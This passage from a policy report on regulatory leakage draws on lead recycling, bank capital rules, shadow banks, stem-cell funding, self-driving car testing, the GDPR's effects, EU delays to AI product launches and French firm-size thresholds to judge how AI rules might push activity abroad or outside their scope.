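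To measure the harm, Tanaka and colleagues compared babies born to mothers living within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with babies born in the same hospital and year to mothers living two to four miles away. In Ministry of Health hospitals, which mainly serve poorer families, the share of babies weighing under 2.5 kilograms rose by 4.8 percentage points, from a base of 12.8%. Across all hospitals, it rose by 2.0 points, from a base of 9.5%. Private hospitals and other public hospitals showed no significant effect. The increase appeared in 2009, with no upward trend before it.

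The case is convincing because the rule changed on a known date, and exports, Mexican output and birth outcomes all changed soon afterwards. But nobody systematically measured airborne lead outside Mexico City in those years, so the link between more recycling and dirtier air is inferred. Tanaka and colleagues also did not estimate the health gains near American plants, so the study doesn't establish whether the rule increased or reduced total harm.

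The study shows that activity leaked but does not estimate k, the relative risk of the leaked activity in the earlier formula. The value of k could have been close to 1 despite the tenfold gap between the two countries' standards, because k compares the leaked work with the American work it replaced, and before 2009 American plants had the same limit as Mexican ones. But k would have been higher if enforcement was weaker in Mexico or more people lived near the plants there.

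After reports of lead exposure near the recyclers drew attention in Mexico, the government eventually responded with its own emission rules for such plants, which took effect in January 2015.

### What predicts leakage

Tanaka and colleagues warn that battery recycling may be unusual, because controlling its pollution is expensive and both the used batteries and the recovered lead are easy to ship. Most industries have only one of those features. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2003) used data on American trade and pollution-control costs by industry from 1978 to 1992 to test whether the rarity of that combination explains why so many studies find little leakage.

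Averaged over all industries and trading partners, a 20% rise in an industry's pollution-control costs was associated with a rise of less than 1% in its net imports. The effect was about five times as strong for trade with countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For trade within the OECD, where standards were similar, the effect was not statistically significant.

Ederington and colleagues found that pollution control costs are a small part of total costs in most industries, and that small costs don't visibly affect trade. The industries with the largest control costs are also the least mobile, as measured by shipping costs, the cost of building a plant and how much firms gain from locating near each other. Cement, for example, is so heavy that makers have to stay close to their customers whatever the rules are. In industries with both high control costs and high mobility,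 pollution rules had a significant effect on trade.

Hanna also found that multinationals reacted more strongly to regulation in industries where imports had long supplied a large share of American consumption. A firm can replace its own output more easily when foreign suppliers and shipping routes already exist. Spare capacity abroad also seems to make this easier, based on the evidence from Hanna's multinationals and the Californian companies.

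A small supplier of one high-risk AI system would spend a larger share on compliance than the most heavily regulated manufacturing sectors spend on pollution control, while a very large AI business would be near the bottom of the manufacturing range. In Levinson and Taylor's data, the 20 sectors with the lowest control costs spent 0.12% of their value added (sales minus bought-in inputs) on them, and the 20 with the highest spent 4.8%. In the earlier compliance examples, the large AI business spent 0.2% of its revenue and the small supplier 15%. Value added is smaller than revenue, so the AI percentages would be higher if they were measured the same way.

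Most AI products are more like lead batteries than cement in how easily production can move abroad, because a company can serve a model to customers from a data centre in another country. Model development is harder to move, because large data centres, like paper mills, are expensive to build and researchers cluster in a few cities. A rule based on where a model runs would therefore probably push more activity abroad than one based on where its developers work.

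## Moving business to lightly supervised firms and places

Lending, laboratory research and road testing are better guides to AI than smelters or cement works. They depend less on heavy equipment and more on people, money and permission, so they can relocate faster. Economists have measured how much lending and research moved after rules changed, while the evidence on self-driving cars comes from a few well-documented cases.

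### Bank lending in Britain

Regulators require banks to fund a minimum share of their loans with shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb losses first. Shareholders' money usually costs a bank more than deposits, so a higher minimum makes lending more expensive.

Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used an unusual British practice to study how capital requirements affect lending. Between 1998 and 2007, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) set a separate minimum capital requirement for each bank, ranging from 8% to 23% of its risk-weighted assets. It changed these requirements 132 times, mostly in response to a bank's management systems and reporting rather than its recent lending. The researchers could therefore treat the changes as a cause of changes in lending, not a result.

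The FSA's minimums covered 104 banks in the study, including locally incorporated subsidiaries of foreign banks. They did not cover 173 branches of foreign banks, which lent in Britain but answered to their home countries' regulators, who typically required only 8%.

When the FSA raised a bank's minimum capital ratio by a tenth, for example from 10% to 11%, the bank cut its lending by about 7%. To see whether foreign branches filled the gap, Aiyar and colleagues compared each branch's lending with regulated banks' lending to the same industries. When the FSA's decisions caused that regulated lending to fall by 1%, the branch's lending rose by about 3%.

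The branches were much smaller than the regulated banks, so a 3% rise in their lending replaced only part of a 1% cut by the banks. The average regulated bank lent £9.5 billion a quarter and the average branch £630 million. A 1% cut by all 104 banks removes about £9.9 billion, and a 3% rise at all 173 branches adds about £3.3 billion. The leakage rate is therefore 3.3 / 9.9, or about a third.

Aiyar and colleagues regard this estimate as a lower bound, because companies could also borrow from banks abroad or sell bonds. Their preliminary work on banking groups that had both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain found stronger shifts between the two. But the FSA changed capital requirements one bank at a time, and a bank may cut lending less when its competitors face the same increase. Aiyar and colleagues caution against treating the estimate as definitive for other countries or later years.

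At a leakage rate of a third, the extra branch loans would have to be more than three times as risky as the loans they replaced for the rule to increase total risk. Aiyar and colleagues did not measure how risky those loans were.

International regulators have since agreed on a partial remedy. Under the Basel III banking accord, countries can raise capital requirements during a credit boom, and other countries' regulators then apply the same increase to their own banks' lending there. The requirement then depends on where the bank lends rather than on who supervises it. This arrangement works only because regulators cooperate, and AI regulators have no comparable agreement.

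### Taking more risk abroad

A bank can also obey strict rules at home and take more risk elsewhere. Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013), in *When the cat's away the mice will play*, looked for this in 16 countries in central and eastern Europe, where western European groups own many of the banks. They matched survey data on 9,613 firms' access to credit with data on which banks had branches in 1,976 cities, towns and villages.

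In the Czech Republic, for example, Austrian, Belgian and French groups own the three main banks. Ongena and colleagues could compare firms in a town where the Austrian-owned bank dominated with similar firms where the Belgian-owned bank did. Both sets of firms faced Czech conditions, so a difference in lending more likely came from the rules in Austria and Belgium.

Banks were more willing to lend abroad to firms without audited accounts, which are harder to assess, when their home countries restricted side businesses such as insurance and property. Ongena and colleagues estimated in a 2011 draft that a bank from a country at the 75th percentile of strictness was 6.9% less likely to reject such a firm than a bank from one at the 25th. Stricter capital rules had a weaker effect, mainly when supervision at home was poor.

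Not every restriction had this effect. Banks that faced less competition at home because rules kept rivals out were more cautious abroad. A bank may seek risk abroad when rules reduce its profits at home, and have less reason to do so when rules protect those profits. Ongena and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, since they could not observe the banks' motives.

The study supports the idea that firms move risk across borders, but it can't give a leakage rate because it doesn't measure how much risk the banks gave up at home. It also shows which banks operated near a firm, but not which one the firm dealt with. Lending to a firm without audited accounts isn't necessarily reckless, since many small firms have none.

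### Lenders outside the rules in the same country

In the United States, many home loans come from shadow banks, which are lenders that take no deposits and are exempt from most banking regulation. They are the closest parallel to an AI system that escapes scrutiny inside a regulated country. The customer, the product and the country stay the same, and only the supplier's legal category changes. Nobody has to relocate, so the moving cost in the earlier example is close to zero. A market-based rule doesn't help, because the exempt supplier already operates in the regulated market.

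Shadow banks nearly doubled their share of new home loans between 2007 and 2015. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, used four increases in the burden on ordinary banks to find out why:

- higher capital requirements
- changes to how banks could count mortgage servicing rights, the right to collect payments on a loan for a fee, towards their capital
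- lawsuits over mortgages
- the transfer of some lenders to a new supervisor after the old one closed

Each change affected some places more than others, depending on which banks operated there. Ordinary banks cut their lending more where the burden was heavier, and shadow banks replaced part of the lost lending.

The size of the effect is less certain. In slides on an earlier draft, Buchak and colleagues reported that shadow banks gained 6.5 percentage points more market share in a county where banks had average exposure to lawsuits than in a county with no exposure. When they controlled for big banks' share of the county's lending, the estimate fell by almost two-thirds, to about 2.3 points. Big banks may also have been retreating from mortgages for other reasons.

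Buchak and colleagues also built a model of the mortgage market in which they could switch regulation and technology on and off separately. In this model, regulation accounts for about 60% of shadow banks' growth and technology, such as online applications, for about 30%. An earlier draft put the split at 55% and 35%, so the exact figures depend on how they set up the model. The 60% is a share of shadow banks' growth, not a leakage rate.

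Shadow banks have gained a large share of the mortgages they can easily resell, but ordinary banks still dominate larger loans. According to *Regulation of the Mortgage Market Must Consider Shadow Banks* (2018), a policy brief from Stanford University's SIEPR, shadow banks' share of loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac will buy rose from about 25% in 2008 to almost 60% in 2017. These two government-backed companies buy mortgages only up to a size limit, and larger loans have had few buyers since the financial crisis. Shadow banks need buyers because they have no deposits with which to fund loans for decades.

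A small AI supplier that falls outside a rule may face a similar limit. It could build a customer-service tool on an open-weight model and take business from a regulated competitor, but it could not offer a service that only the most capable closed models can perform.

The policy brief also simulates the effect of raising banks' capital requirement to 9%, compared with 6% in 2015. Large loans would fall by 40% and the mortgages that banks keep by 71%. Much of the lending would move to shadow banks, which sell their loans, so the risk of default would move to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and ultimately to taxpayers. Similarly, a less scrutinized AI system may harm someone other than the customer who chose it.

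According to the slides, shadow banks' loans were only slightly more likely to default than ordinary banks' loans. But shadow banks made about three-quarters of the loans backed by the Federal Housing Administration, a particularly risky part of the market. The relative risk of the leaked loans, k, therefore depends on whether the comparison covers similar loans or all of each group's lending.

The pattern extends beyond mortgages. *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* (Seru, 2019) describes an accounting change that made American banks hold capital against more than $600 billion of loans they had previously kept off their books. Applications to LendingClub, an online lender, rose by about 25% in places where the affected banks were important.

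Sometimes the regulated firm owns the less regulated one. *Mortgage Companies and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Demyanyk and Loutskina, 2012) found that American banking groups ran their risky mortgage business through affiliated mortgage companies, where regulators enforced the rules only weakly. An AI company could similarly give a subsidiary or contractor the work that would attract the most scrutiny, unless the law counts affiliates together, as California's SB 53 does for revenue.

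### Stem-cell research after 2001

In August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. The limit applied only to federal money, so a laboratory could still study newer lines with private or state funding or through a partner abroad.

In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern measured the effect by counting later papers that cited 16 important early articles on embryonic stem cells. They compared papers by American authors with papers by authors elsewhere, before and after the policy. They made the same comparison for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had also pioneered that field, in 1998, but the policy didn't affect it.

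American output fell 35 to 40% below the level Furman and colleagues would have expected. The gap was about 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 they could no longer detect a difference from the rest of the world.

The choice of comparison group matters here for the reason Butts gives. The policy probably affected other stem-cell research too, since scientists who lost funding for embryonic cells could switch to adult or animal cells. When Furman and colleagues used that research as the comparison group in a check, they found a significant gap only in 2002 and 2003. Similarly, the main estimate may overstate the American loss because foreign scientists may have picked up some of the work.

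Well-funded institutions recovered first. Research at the top 25 American universities returned almost to the expected level after 2003, while research at other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. It kept the work physically separate from federally funded research. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards. Interviews by Furman and colleagues suggest that the policy hurt most where scientists depended on federal money.

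Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, examined 1,847 papers published up to 2010 and reached a different conclusion. Americans contributed to 34% of the papers, the same share as in RNA interference, so they found no significant overall loss. The two studies can be reconciled because only 42 of those papers appeared in the first five years after the field's founding discovery in 1998. A steep fall during those years would barely affect the total for the whole decade.

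Within the United States, the research became concentrated in states that paid for it. Publications grew quickly in five states that began funding the work in 2005 or 2006, including California and Massachusetts, and declined in states that never did. American scientists also collaborated with colleagues in countries with permissive rules 3.9 times as often as with those in restrictive countries, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields. Some of the concentration would have happened anyway, because states with strong laboratories had more reason to fund them.

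The limits on federal money appear to have delayed American research by a few years and moved some of it. Outright restrictions had a larger effect. Countries such as Germany, Japan and France, which Vakili and colleagues class as restrictive, produced 11% of embryonic stem-cell papers but 25 to 28% of papers in the comparison fields. Scientists who lose one funder can find another, but few will emigrate to avoid a ban. An AI rule attached to government grants or contracts would probably work more like the American funding limits than like a ban, at least for companies with other sources of money.

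### Testing and launching self-driving cars

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving cars, with an employee behind the wheel. California required a testing permit, which cost $150. Permit holders had to report collisions and, once a year, how often drivers had taken control from the software. Twenty companies already had permits, but Uber argued that it didn't need one because its cars could not drive without human supervision. A week after the launch, the state revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber trucked them to Arizona, which required no such permit and whose governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed the company.

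The fee can't explain Uber's move to Arizona, but California's reporting requirement might. Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between driver interventions, according to internal documents that the New York Times obtained in 2018. Waymo had reported an average of nearly 5,600 miles in California in 2017. Companies count interventions differently and drive on different roads, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap fits the argument that firms with poor results gain most from avoiding disclosure. Uber did obtain a California permit for two cars in March 2017, so it wasn't avoiding disclosure entirely.

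On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone. The investigators mainly blamed the driver's inattention, but also listed Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

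A California permit probably would not have prevented the crash, because the state relied on trained drivers and company reports and did not inspect the software. One crash is also too little evidence to judge whether testing that moves to a laxer state is more dangerous on average. Ducey suspended Uber's tests within days, and the company closed its Arizona operation that May. It resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh in December 2018 and agreed to sell its self-driving division two years later.

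Passenger services are harder to move than tests. A company can test its cars on any suitable road, but it can serve riders in San Francisco only by driving there. So although a state's rules for driverless taxis apply because of where the car drives, they are market-based in practice. The three states below had very different rules when companies launched services in 2025.

| State | Permission for driverless passenger service in 2025 | Regular reports to the state | Services |
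|---|---|---|---|
| California | Permits from the motor vehicle department and the utilities commission | Collisions, testing and passenger trips | Waymo in San Francisco and Los Angeles; Zoox began limited rides in San Francisco in 2025 |
| Texas | No special state permit; a law passed that year added one from 2026 | Few | Waymo and Tesla in Austin, both from 2025 |
| Arizona | Company certifies that its cars meet the state's conditions | Few | Waymo in the Phoenix area, open to the public without drivers since 2020 |

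Light rules do not seem to be the main factor in where companies put their driverless cars. Texas and Arizona have lighter rules than California, and Waymo opened its first public driverless service in Arizona, but by the end of 2025 it had more cars in California than in all other states combined. California has large, wealthy cities with many taxi customers, and Waymo's engineers work nearby. These advantages evidently outweighed the burden of getting permits.

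Waymo's newer launches look more like a response to rules. It opened in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and Miami in early 2026, and then began service in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Texas, Georgia and Florida all had permissive laws when Waymo chose these cities. But the cities also have mild winters, wide roads and growing populations, so the choice of cities alone doesn't show whether the laws or these conditions drew Waymo there. The effect of rules is clearer in New York, where a law requiring a human driver kept companies out of one of the country's largest taxi markets. No company was running a driverless service there at the end of 2025. Companies did enter California, which required permits but did not ban driverless service.

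Tesla's launches in Texas and California allow a closer comparison. In June 2025 the company began carrying passengers in Austin with nobody in the driver's seat and an employee in the passenger seat. When it started a ride service around San Francisco a month later, it had no permit for driverless operation and kept a person behind the wheel. California's rules determined which version of the service people there received, though they didn't keep Tesla out. Texans got the version with less human control, from a company with far less experience of driverless operation than Waymo.

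A company can't always escape a regulator's decision by working elsewhere, as happened with Cruise, then owned by General Motors. In October 2023 one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open about what happened. Texas and Arizona had not suspended Cruise, but within days it stopped driverless operations nationwide to rebuild public trust. Companies must also report serious crashes involving automated vehicles to the federal road-safety regulator, whichever state they operate in, so they can hide less by moving than they could when Uber left California.

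## Withdrawing products and cutting features

Uber could move its test cars to Arizona because California's permit requirement applied only to cars on Californian roads. Under a market-based rule, moving doesn't lower a company's oversight costs. The company can lower them only by offering less in the regulated market, which might mean leaving, launching later or selling a version that triggers fewer duties.

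Cutting features is often the cheapest option. Suppose a product earns €10 million a year in the EU before oversight costs, and full compliance costs €4 million. One feature, such as memory of past conversations, accounts for €2 million of the earnings but €3 million of the compliance cost. The company earns €6 million if it sells the whole product, €7 million if it drops the feature, and nothing if it leaves, so it has a reason to cut the feature even though the whole product is profitable.

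Fines based on worldwide revenue make leaving more attractive to companies that earn only a small share of their revenue in the regulated market. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. Suppose a company earns a share s of its revenue in the EU, has a profit margin of m, and faces a probability q of the 4% fine each year. As fractions of worldwide revenue, its EU profit is m × s and its expected fine is 0.04 × q, so it does better to leave if s is below 0.04q / m. With a 5% chance of a fine and a 10% profit margin, it does better to leave if it earns less than 2% of its revenue in the EU.

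### What the GDPR did to websites and apps

The GDPR became law in April 2016 and took effect on 25 May 2018. It covers any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based. It is the best-measured market-based rule on digital products, but its reach makes it hard to study because few online companies were clearly unaffected.

The clearest evidence of companies cutting features comes from websites. Most sites use outside vendors to sell advertising, host video or count visitors, and these vendors often receive visitors' personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the vendors on more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018, browsing as if from France. One week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer vendors. Three-quarters of that drop came within two days of the deadline, so it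 is hard to attribute to anything else.

Sites with a small share of EU visitors cut more vendors than sites with a large share or none. Johnson and colleagues suggest that fines based on worldwide revenue may be the reason, which fits the calculation above.

Sites mostly kept their largest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. It rose whether or not a site asked visitors for consent, which suggests that the sites' own choices caused the increase.

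By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels, though use of advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely, was still 6% lower. Websites may have gone back to old habits because EU regulators did not fine this industry until the end of 2020. But websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to separate that growth from a return to old habits. They also could not tell whether the dropped vendors treated personal data worse than the ones that stayed. For a while, fewer companies received EU residents' data, but the largest ones collected a bigger share of it.

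The most striking and most disputed estimate concerns phone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps available fell by about a third within a year, from 2.8 million at the end of 2017. The number leaving the store each quarter rose from about 100,000 to 600,000 as GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

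A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google caused most of the app exits. In 2018, Google began removing outdated apps on a large scale for the first time in the store's ten years. The number of apps started falling in late March, two months before the GDPR took effect, when more than 116,000 disappeared in a single day. Apple had always cleared out old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the GDPR, about the same as before.

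Janßen and colleagues looked for a group of developers unaffected by the GDPR but found none. In the year after the law, 42% of apps from EU developers exited, compared with 38 to 50% of apps from six distant countries such as Japan and India. Similar exit rates would be expected if the GDPR affected every developer with European users, but also if Google purged old apps everywhere.

I would put more weight on the fall in new apps than on the million apps that disappeared, because the fall also happened in Apple's store, where Google's policies did not apply. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one.

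The apps that exited had accounted for only about 3% of usage, so most people would hardly have noticed their loss. But usage of new apps fell by 45%, almost as much as the number of new apps. If developers could tell in advance which apps would fail, the law would have deterred mainly failures, and usage would have fallen much less. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the missing new apps would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from the store by about a third, though that figure depends on their model of how easily one app replaces another.

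It is harder to say whether the lost apps were harmful. Among apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, 30% exited within a quarter, compared with 16% of the others. But asking for a permission doesn't prove misuse, and Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy.

Apps that left the German version of the store also left its versions for non-EU countries. To the extent that the GDPR caused those exits, a rule tied to the EU market removed products from countries it was not meant to cover, which is the reverse of leakage.

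### Investment and data use after the GDPR

A rule can also stop products from being built by making investors wary. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture capital deals in the EU, the United States and other countries from 2014 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of deals in EU ventures fell by 26% relative to American ones. The fall was about 31% for ventures that relied heavily on data and 30% for those under three years old, according to the publisher's summary, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (INFORMS, 2021).

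Foreign investors pulled back the most. Their deals with EU ventures fell by 22% relative to the American trend, compared with 12% for investors from the venture's own country.

The 26% figure overstates Europe's loss if some of the money went to American ventures instead, for the reason Butts gives. If the two markets were the same size, for example, moving 15% of Europe's deals to America would produce the whole gap. But Jia and colleagues found a similar fall relative to countries outside the United States, so diversion to America alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Deal counts also don't measure whether the unfunded ventures would have been useful or intrusive.

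Something other than privacy regulation may have hurt European start-ups in 2018. To address this, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compared industries that depend more on data with industries that depend less, on both sides of the Atlantic. In the data-dependent European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19% relative to the others, a pattern that a general European slump would not produce.

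Jia and colleagues conclude that a country whose investors usually send money abroad can gain when another country tightens its rules, because more of that money stays at home. Each country may then prefer lax rules, even if all would be better off sharing strict ones. This conclusion also applies to AI rules.

Companies that stayed in business cut their use of data. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than they would have if they had followed the trend of similar American firms. The researchers infer that the law raised the cost of using data by about 22%, and by less for larger firms.

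Total production costs rose far less, by 0.6% for software firms and 0.1% for manufacturers, because data is a small part of most firms' spending. A similar rule would probably raise costs more for an AI developer, because data is one of its main inputs. The study covers only firms that operate in a single region, so it can't show whether multinationals moved data elsewhere. It also doesn't show whether the firms stopped storing useful customer records or old, unneeded files that might have attracted thieves.

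### AI products held back in Europe

Since 2023 several large companies have released AI products in Europe late or without some features. In June 2024 Apple said it would withhold three new features from EU users that year, including Apple Intelligence, its set of AI tools for writing, summarising and search. Macfarlanes' *Digital Markets Act casts uncertainty over EU launch of Apple Intelligence* reports that Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to make some of their services work with rivals' products. Apple told the Guardian that this requirement would force it to weaken users' privacy and security, according to Agence Europe's *Apple delays arrival of its new AI services in Europe*.

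Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called the decision a "stunning, open declaration" that Apple was using AI to shut out competitors. Apple's later releases fit either account. It released Apple Intelligence on Macs in the EU in October 2024, at the same time as elsewhere, because the act's duties for Apple covered the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not the Mac's. It released the features on iPhones in the EU five months later.

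| Product | What happened | Legal ground | Arrival in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Blocked in Italy from 31 March 2023 | Privacy: an order from Italy's data protection authority | Returned to Italy on 28 April 2023 |
| Bard (Google) | Left out of a launch in 180 countries in May 2023 | Privacy: Ireland's regulator wanted more information | July 2023 |
| Meta AI | European launch put off in June 2024 | Privacy: training on Europeans' public posts | March 2025, at first with text chat only |
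| Llama models that process images (Meta) | Licence excluded EU-based companies from September 2024 | "Unpredictable" regulation, reportedly mainly privacy law | Same exclusion in the April 2025 licence |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Withheld in June 2024 | Competition: Digital Markets Act | March 2025 |
| iPhone Mirroring (Apple) | Withheld in June 2024 | Competition: Digital Markets Act | Still missing at the end of 2025 |
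| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode (OpenAI) | Left out of the September 2024 launch | No specific law | October 2024 |
| Sora, a video generator (OpenAI) | Left out of the December 2024 launch | No specific law | February 2025 |

Most of these products arrived within a year, and companies changed some of them to make their release possible. OpenAI returned to Italy after adding an age check and a way for Europeans to object to their data being used for training. Meta had said that without European data it could offer only a "second-rate experience", but it eventually launched an assistant that it had not trained on its EU users' data.

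None of the companies named the AI Act as its main reason. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, after all these decisions, and its duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun. A company might have held back in anticipation of these duties, but OpenAI also withheld Sora from Britain and Switzerland, where the Act doesn't apply.

The companies' explanations need some caution, because a company that dislikes a law gains by blaming it for a delay. Companies also launch in stages for ordinary reasons such as language and computing capacity, and voice mode's four-week delay may have been no more than that. Meta's exclusion is also less complete than it looks, since anyone can copy an open-weight model once it is online. (A later section covers users who get round such restrictions.)

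### Small developers

Small developers' cuts rarely make the news, unlike large companies' delays, so surveys are the main evidence of them. TechnoMetrica's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) covered 557 technology companies with up to 250 employees. Of those that develop AI, 35% said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with EU rules, and 60% said they had not. About half of the sample develops AI, so the 35% is roughly 100 companies.

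The App Association, a trade group that campaigns for lighter rules, commissioned the survey. The group has confirmed that Apple supplied more than half of its sponsorship revenue in 2020, according to Gizmodo's *Apple’s Quietly Funding an ‘Astroturf Lobbying Group’ Claiming to Represent App Developers*. "Removed or downgraded" also seems too strong, because a third of these developers, when asked what they had changed, listed disclaimers that they had added or expanded. The survey also had no question about which law was responsible.

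In parallel surveys, 58% of developers in Europe and 44% in the United States reported that regulation had delayed a launch, although the United States has no comparable national law. The 14-point gap is a better guide to Europe's extra burden than the 58%.

The association also estimates that delays cost the average company $109,000 to $375,000 a year, but the estimate contains a serious error. Most of the estimated cost is money that companies would have saved by using AI tools sooner. For a year's delay, the association multiplies operating expenses of $1.75 million by 17.85%, which gives about $312,000 in lost savings. The percentage combines the share of companies that save money with AI, the share that face delays and two other adjustments, but it leaves out how much AI saves. The median saving in the survey was 8.9% of costs, and including it reduces the lost savings to about $28,000.

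Most of the companies in the survey still expected regulation to speed up AI adoption by creating clarity and trust. The largest group, 43%, expected compliance to cost between $5,000 and $25,000 a year, or at most about 1.2% of the sample's median revenue. Only 5% expected to spend more than $100,000. The one-product supplier in the earlier example, with costs of €300,000, would therefore be unusual among these companies, most of which probably don't sell high-risk systems.

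### Why organisations abandon AI projects

Regulation is one of many reasons for dropping an AI project, and how important it appears depends on which projects researchers study. *To Build or Not to Build* examined 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents and found legal or regulatory concerns in about 40% of them, often involving data protection and anti-discrimination laws. But 85% of the systems were already in use when their owners dropped them, and systems usually enter such a database because they have caused controversy.

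The same study covered 17 projects from practitioners' own work, and legal concerns featured in only one. Technical problems, such as poor data or weak performance, featured in 14, and shortages of money, staff or computing power in nine. The organisation had continued five of the 17 projects against the respondent's judgement. The sample is tiny and the respondents volunteered, so the exact proportions mean little. Still, the results suggest that many projects are abandoned for reasons that would exist without any regulation, and that a count of abandoned projects would greatly overstate the effect of a new rule.

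Some abandoned systems also continue in another form. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed its facial analysis and kept selling the rest. In three of the practitioners' cases, the organisation found it cheaper or easier to have someone else build the system. If a rule prompted such a switch, the organisation would report one fewer project but keep using AI, now built by a supplier whose testing might be better or worse than its own.

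## Staying below thresholds and outside legal definitions

A firm can also fall outside a rule without moving its product, customers or offices. Many rules exempt firms below a certain size or cover only systems that meet a legal definition, and the main duties in AI rules often apply when a firm releases a product. Non-bank mortgage lenders show how much business a difference in legal category can attract. The evidence on size is the most detailed, because economists can count the firms above and below a threshold.

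### French firms with 49 employees

French labour law becomes much more demanding when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found in French tax records far more manufacturers with 49 employees than with 50. About 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed the same size the following year, compared with 4% of firms with 47.

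To work out what the rules cost, Garicano and colleagues had to estimate how many firms of each size France would have without the rules. The number of firms usually falls with size along a smooth curve called a power law. They estimated an exponent of about 1.8, which implies about 2^1.8, or 3.5, times as many firms with 20 employees as with 40. French firms follow the curve up to the mid-40s, pile up at 49 and are scarce just above it. From about 59 employees, the number of firms again falls with the same exponent, but at a level estimated to be about 9% lower. This lower level suggests that the cost keeps rising with each worker, since a one-off cost of crossing the threshold would explain only the pile-up and the gap.

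In their model, the drop in level and the cost are linked by

T = τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ)),

where T is the level of the curve above the threshold relative to the level below it, τ is one plus the equivalent tax on wages, β is the exponent and θ measures how output grows with the workforce. With θ at 0.8, doubling the workforce raises output by 74%, and a T of 0.91 implies a tax of 2.3%. With θ at 0.5, the same drop implies a tax of 5.9%. So the cost estimate depends heavily on an assumption that has nothing to do with regulation.

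It also depends on firms reporting their size honestly, and many did not. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) counted employees from payroll records, which are hard to falsify, and the spike in firms with 49 employees disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported their workforce rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold, and firms were most likely to understate by exactly the number that brought them down to 49.

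The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared workforce reached 50, but hardly changed when the real workforce did. Firms that under-reported their workforce grew about as fast as those that did not, so many of them seem to have avoided the duties without staying small.

Garicano and colleagues had doubted that cheating mattered much, because France employed more than 2,000 inspectors and threatened heavy fines. Askenazy and colleagues reply that inspectors had little reason to check reported headcount, which affected no tax. Garicano and colleagues got similar cost estimates from payroll data, because most of their estimate comes from the lower level of the curve above the threshold rather than from the spike just below it. The under-reporting therefore casts more doubt on the claim that firms stop hiring at 49 than on the claim that the rules impose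 a cost on larger firms.

A threshold may also discourage firms from developing new products. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) followed about 182,000 French firms from 1994 to 2007. Larger firms were more likely to hold patents, but the share with patents dipped just below the 50-employee threshold. Firms normally patent more when demand grows in their export markets, but those just below the threshold responded less. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules that apply from 50 employees reduced total French innovation by 5.7%, equivalent to lowering annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

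The loss was confined to minor improvements. A firm that expects a major invention to carry it far past 50 employees has little reason to hold back. But Aghion and colleagues also measured size from tax records, and Askenazy and colleagues found that firms that under-reported their size performed worse economically than similar firms that reported it correctly. Some of the dip may therefore reflect which firms declare 49 employees.

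### Avoiding audits under Sarbanes-Oxley

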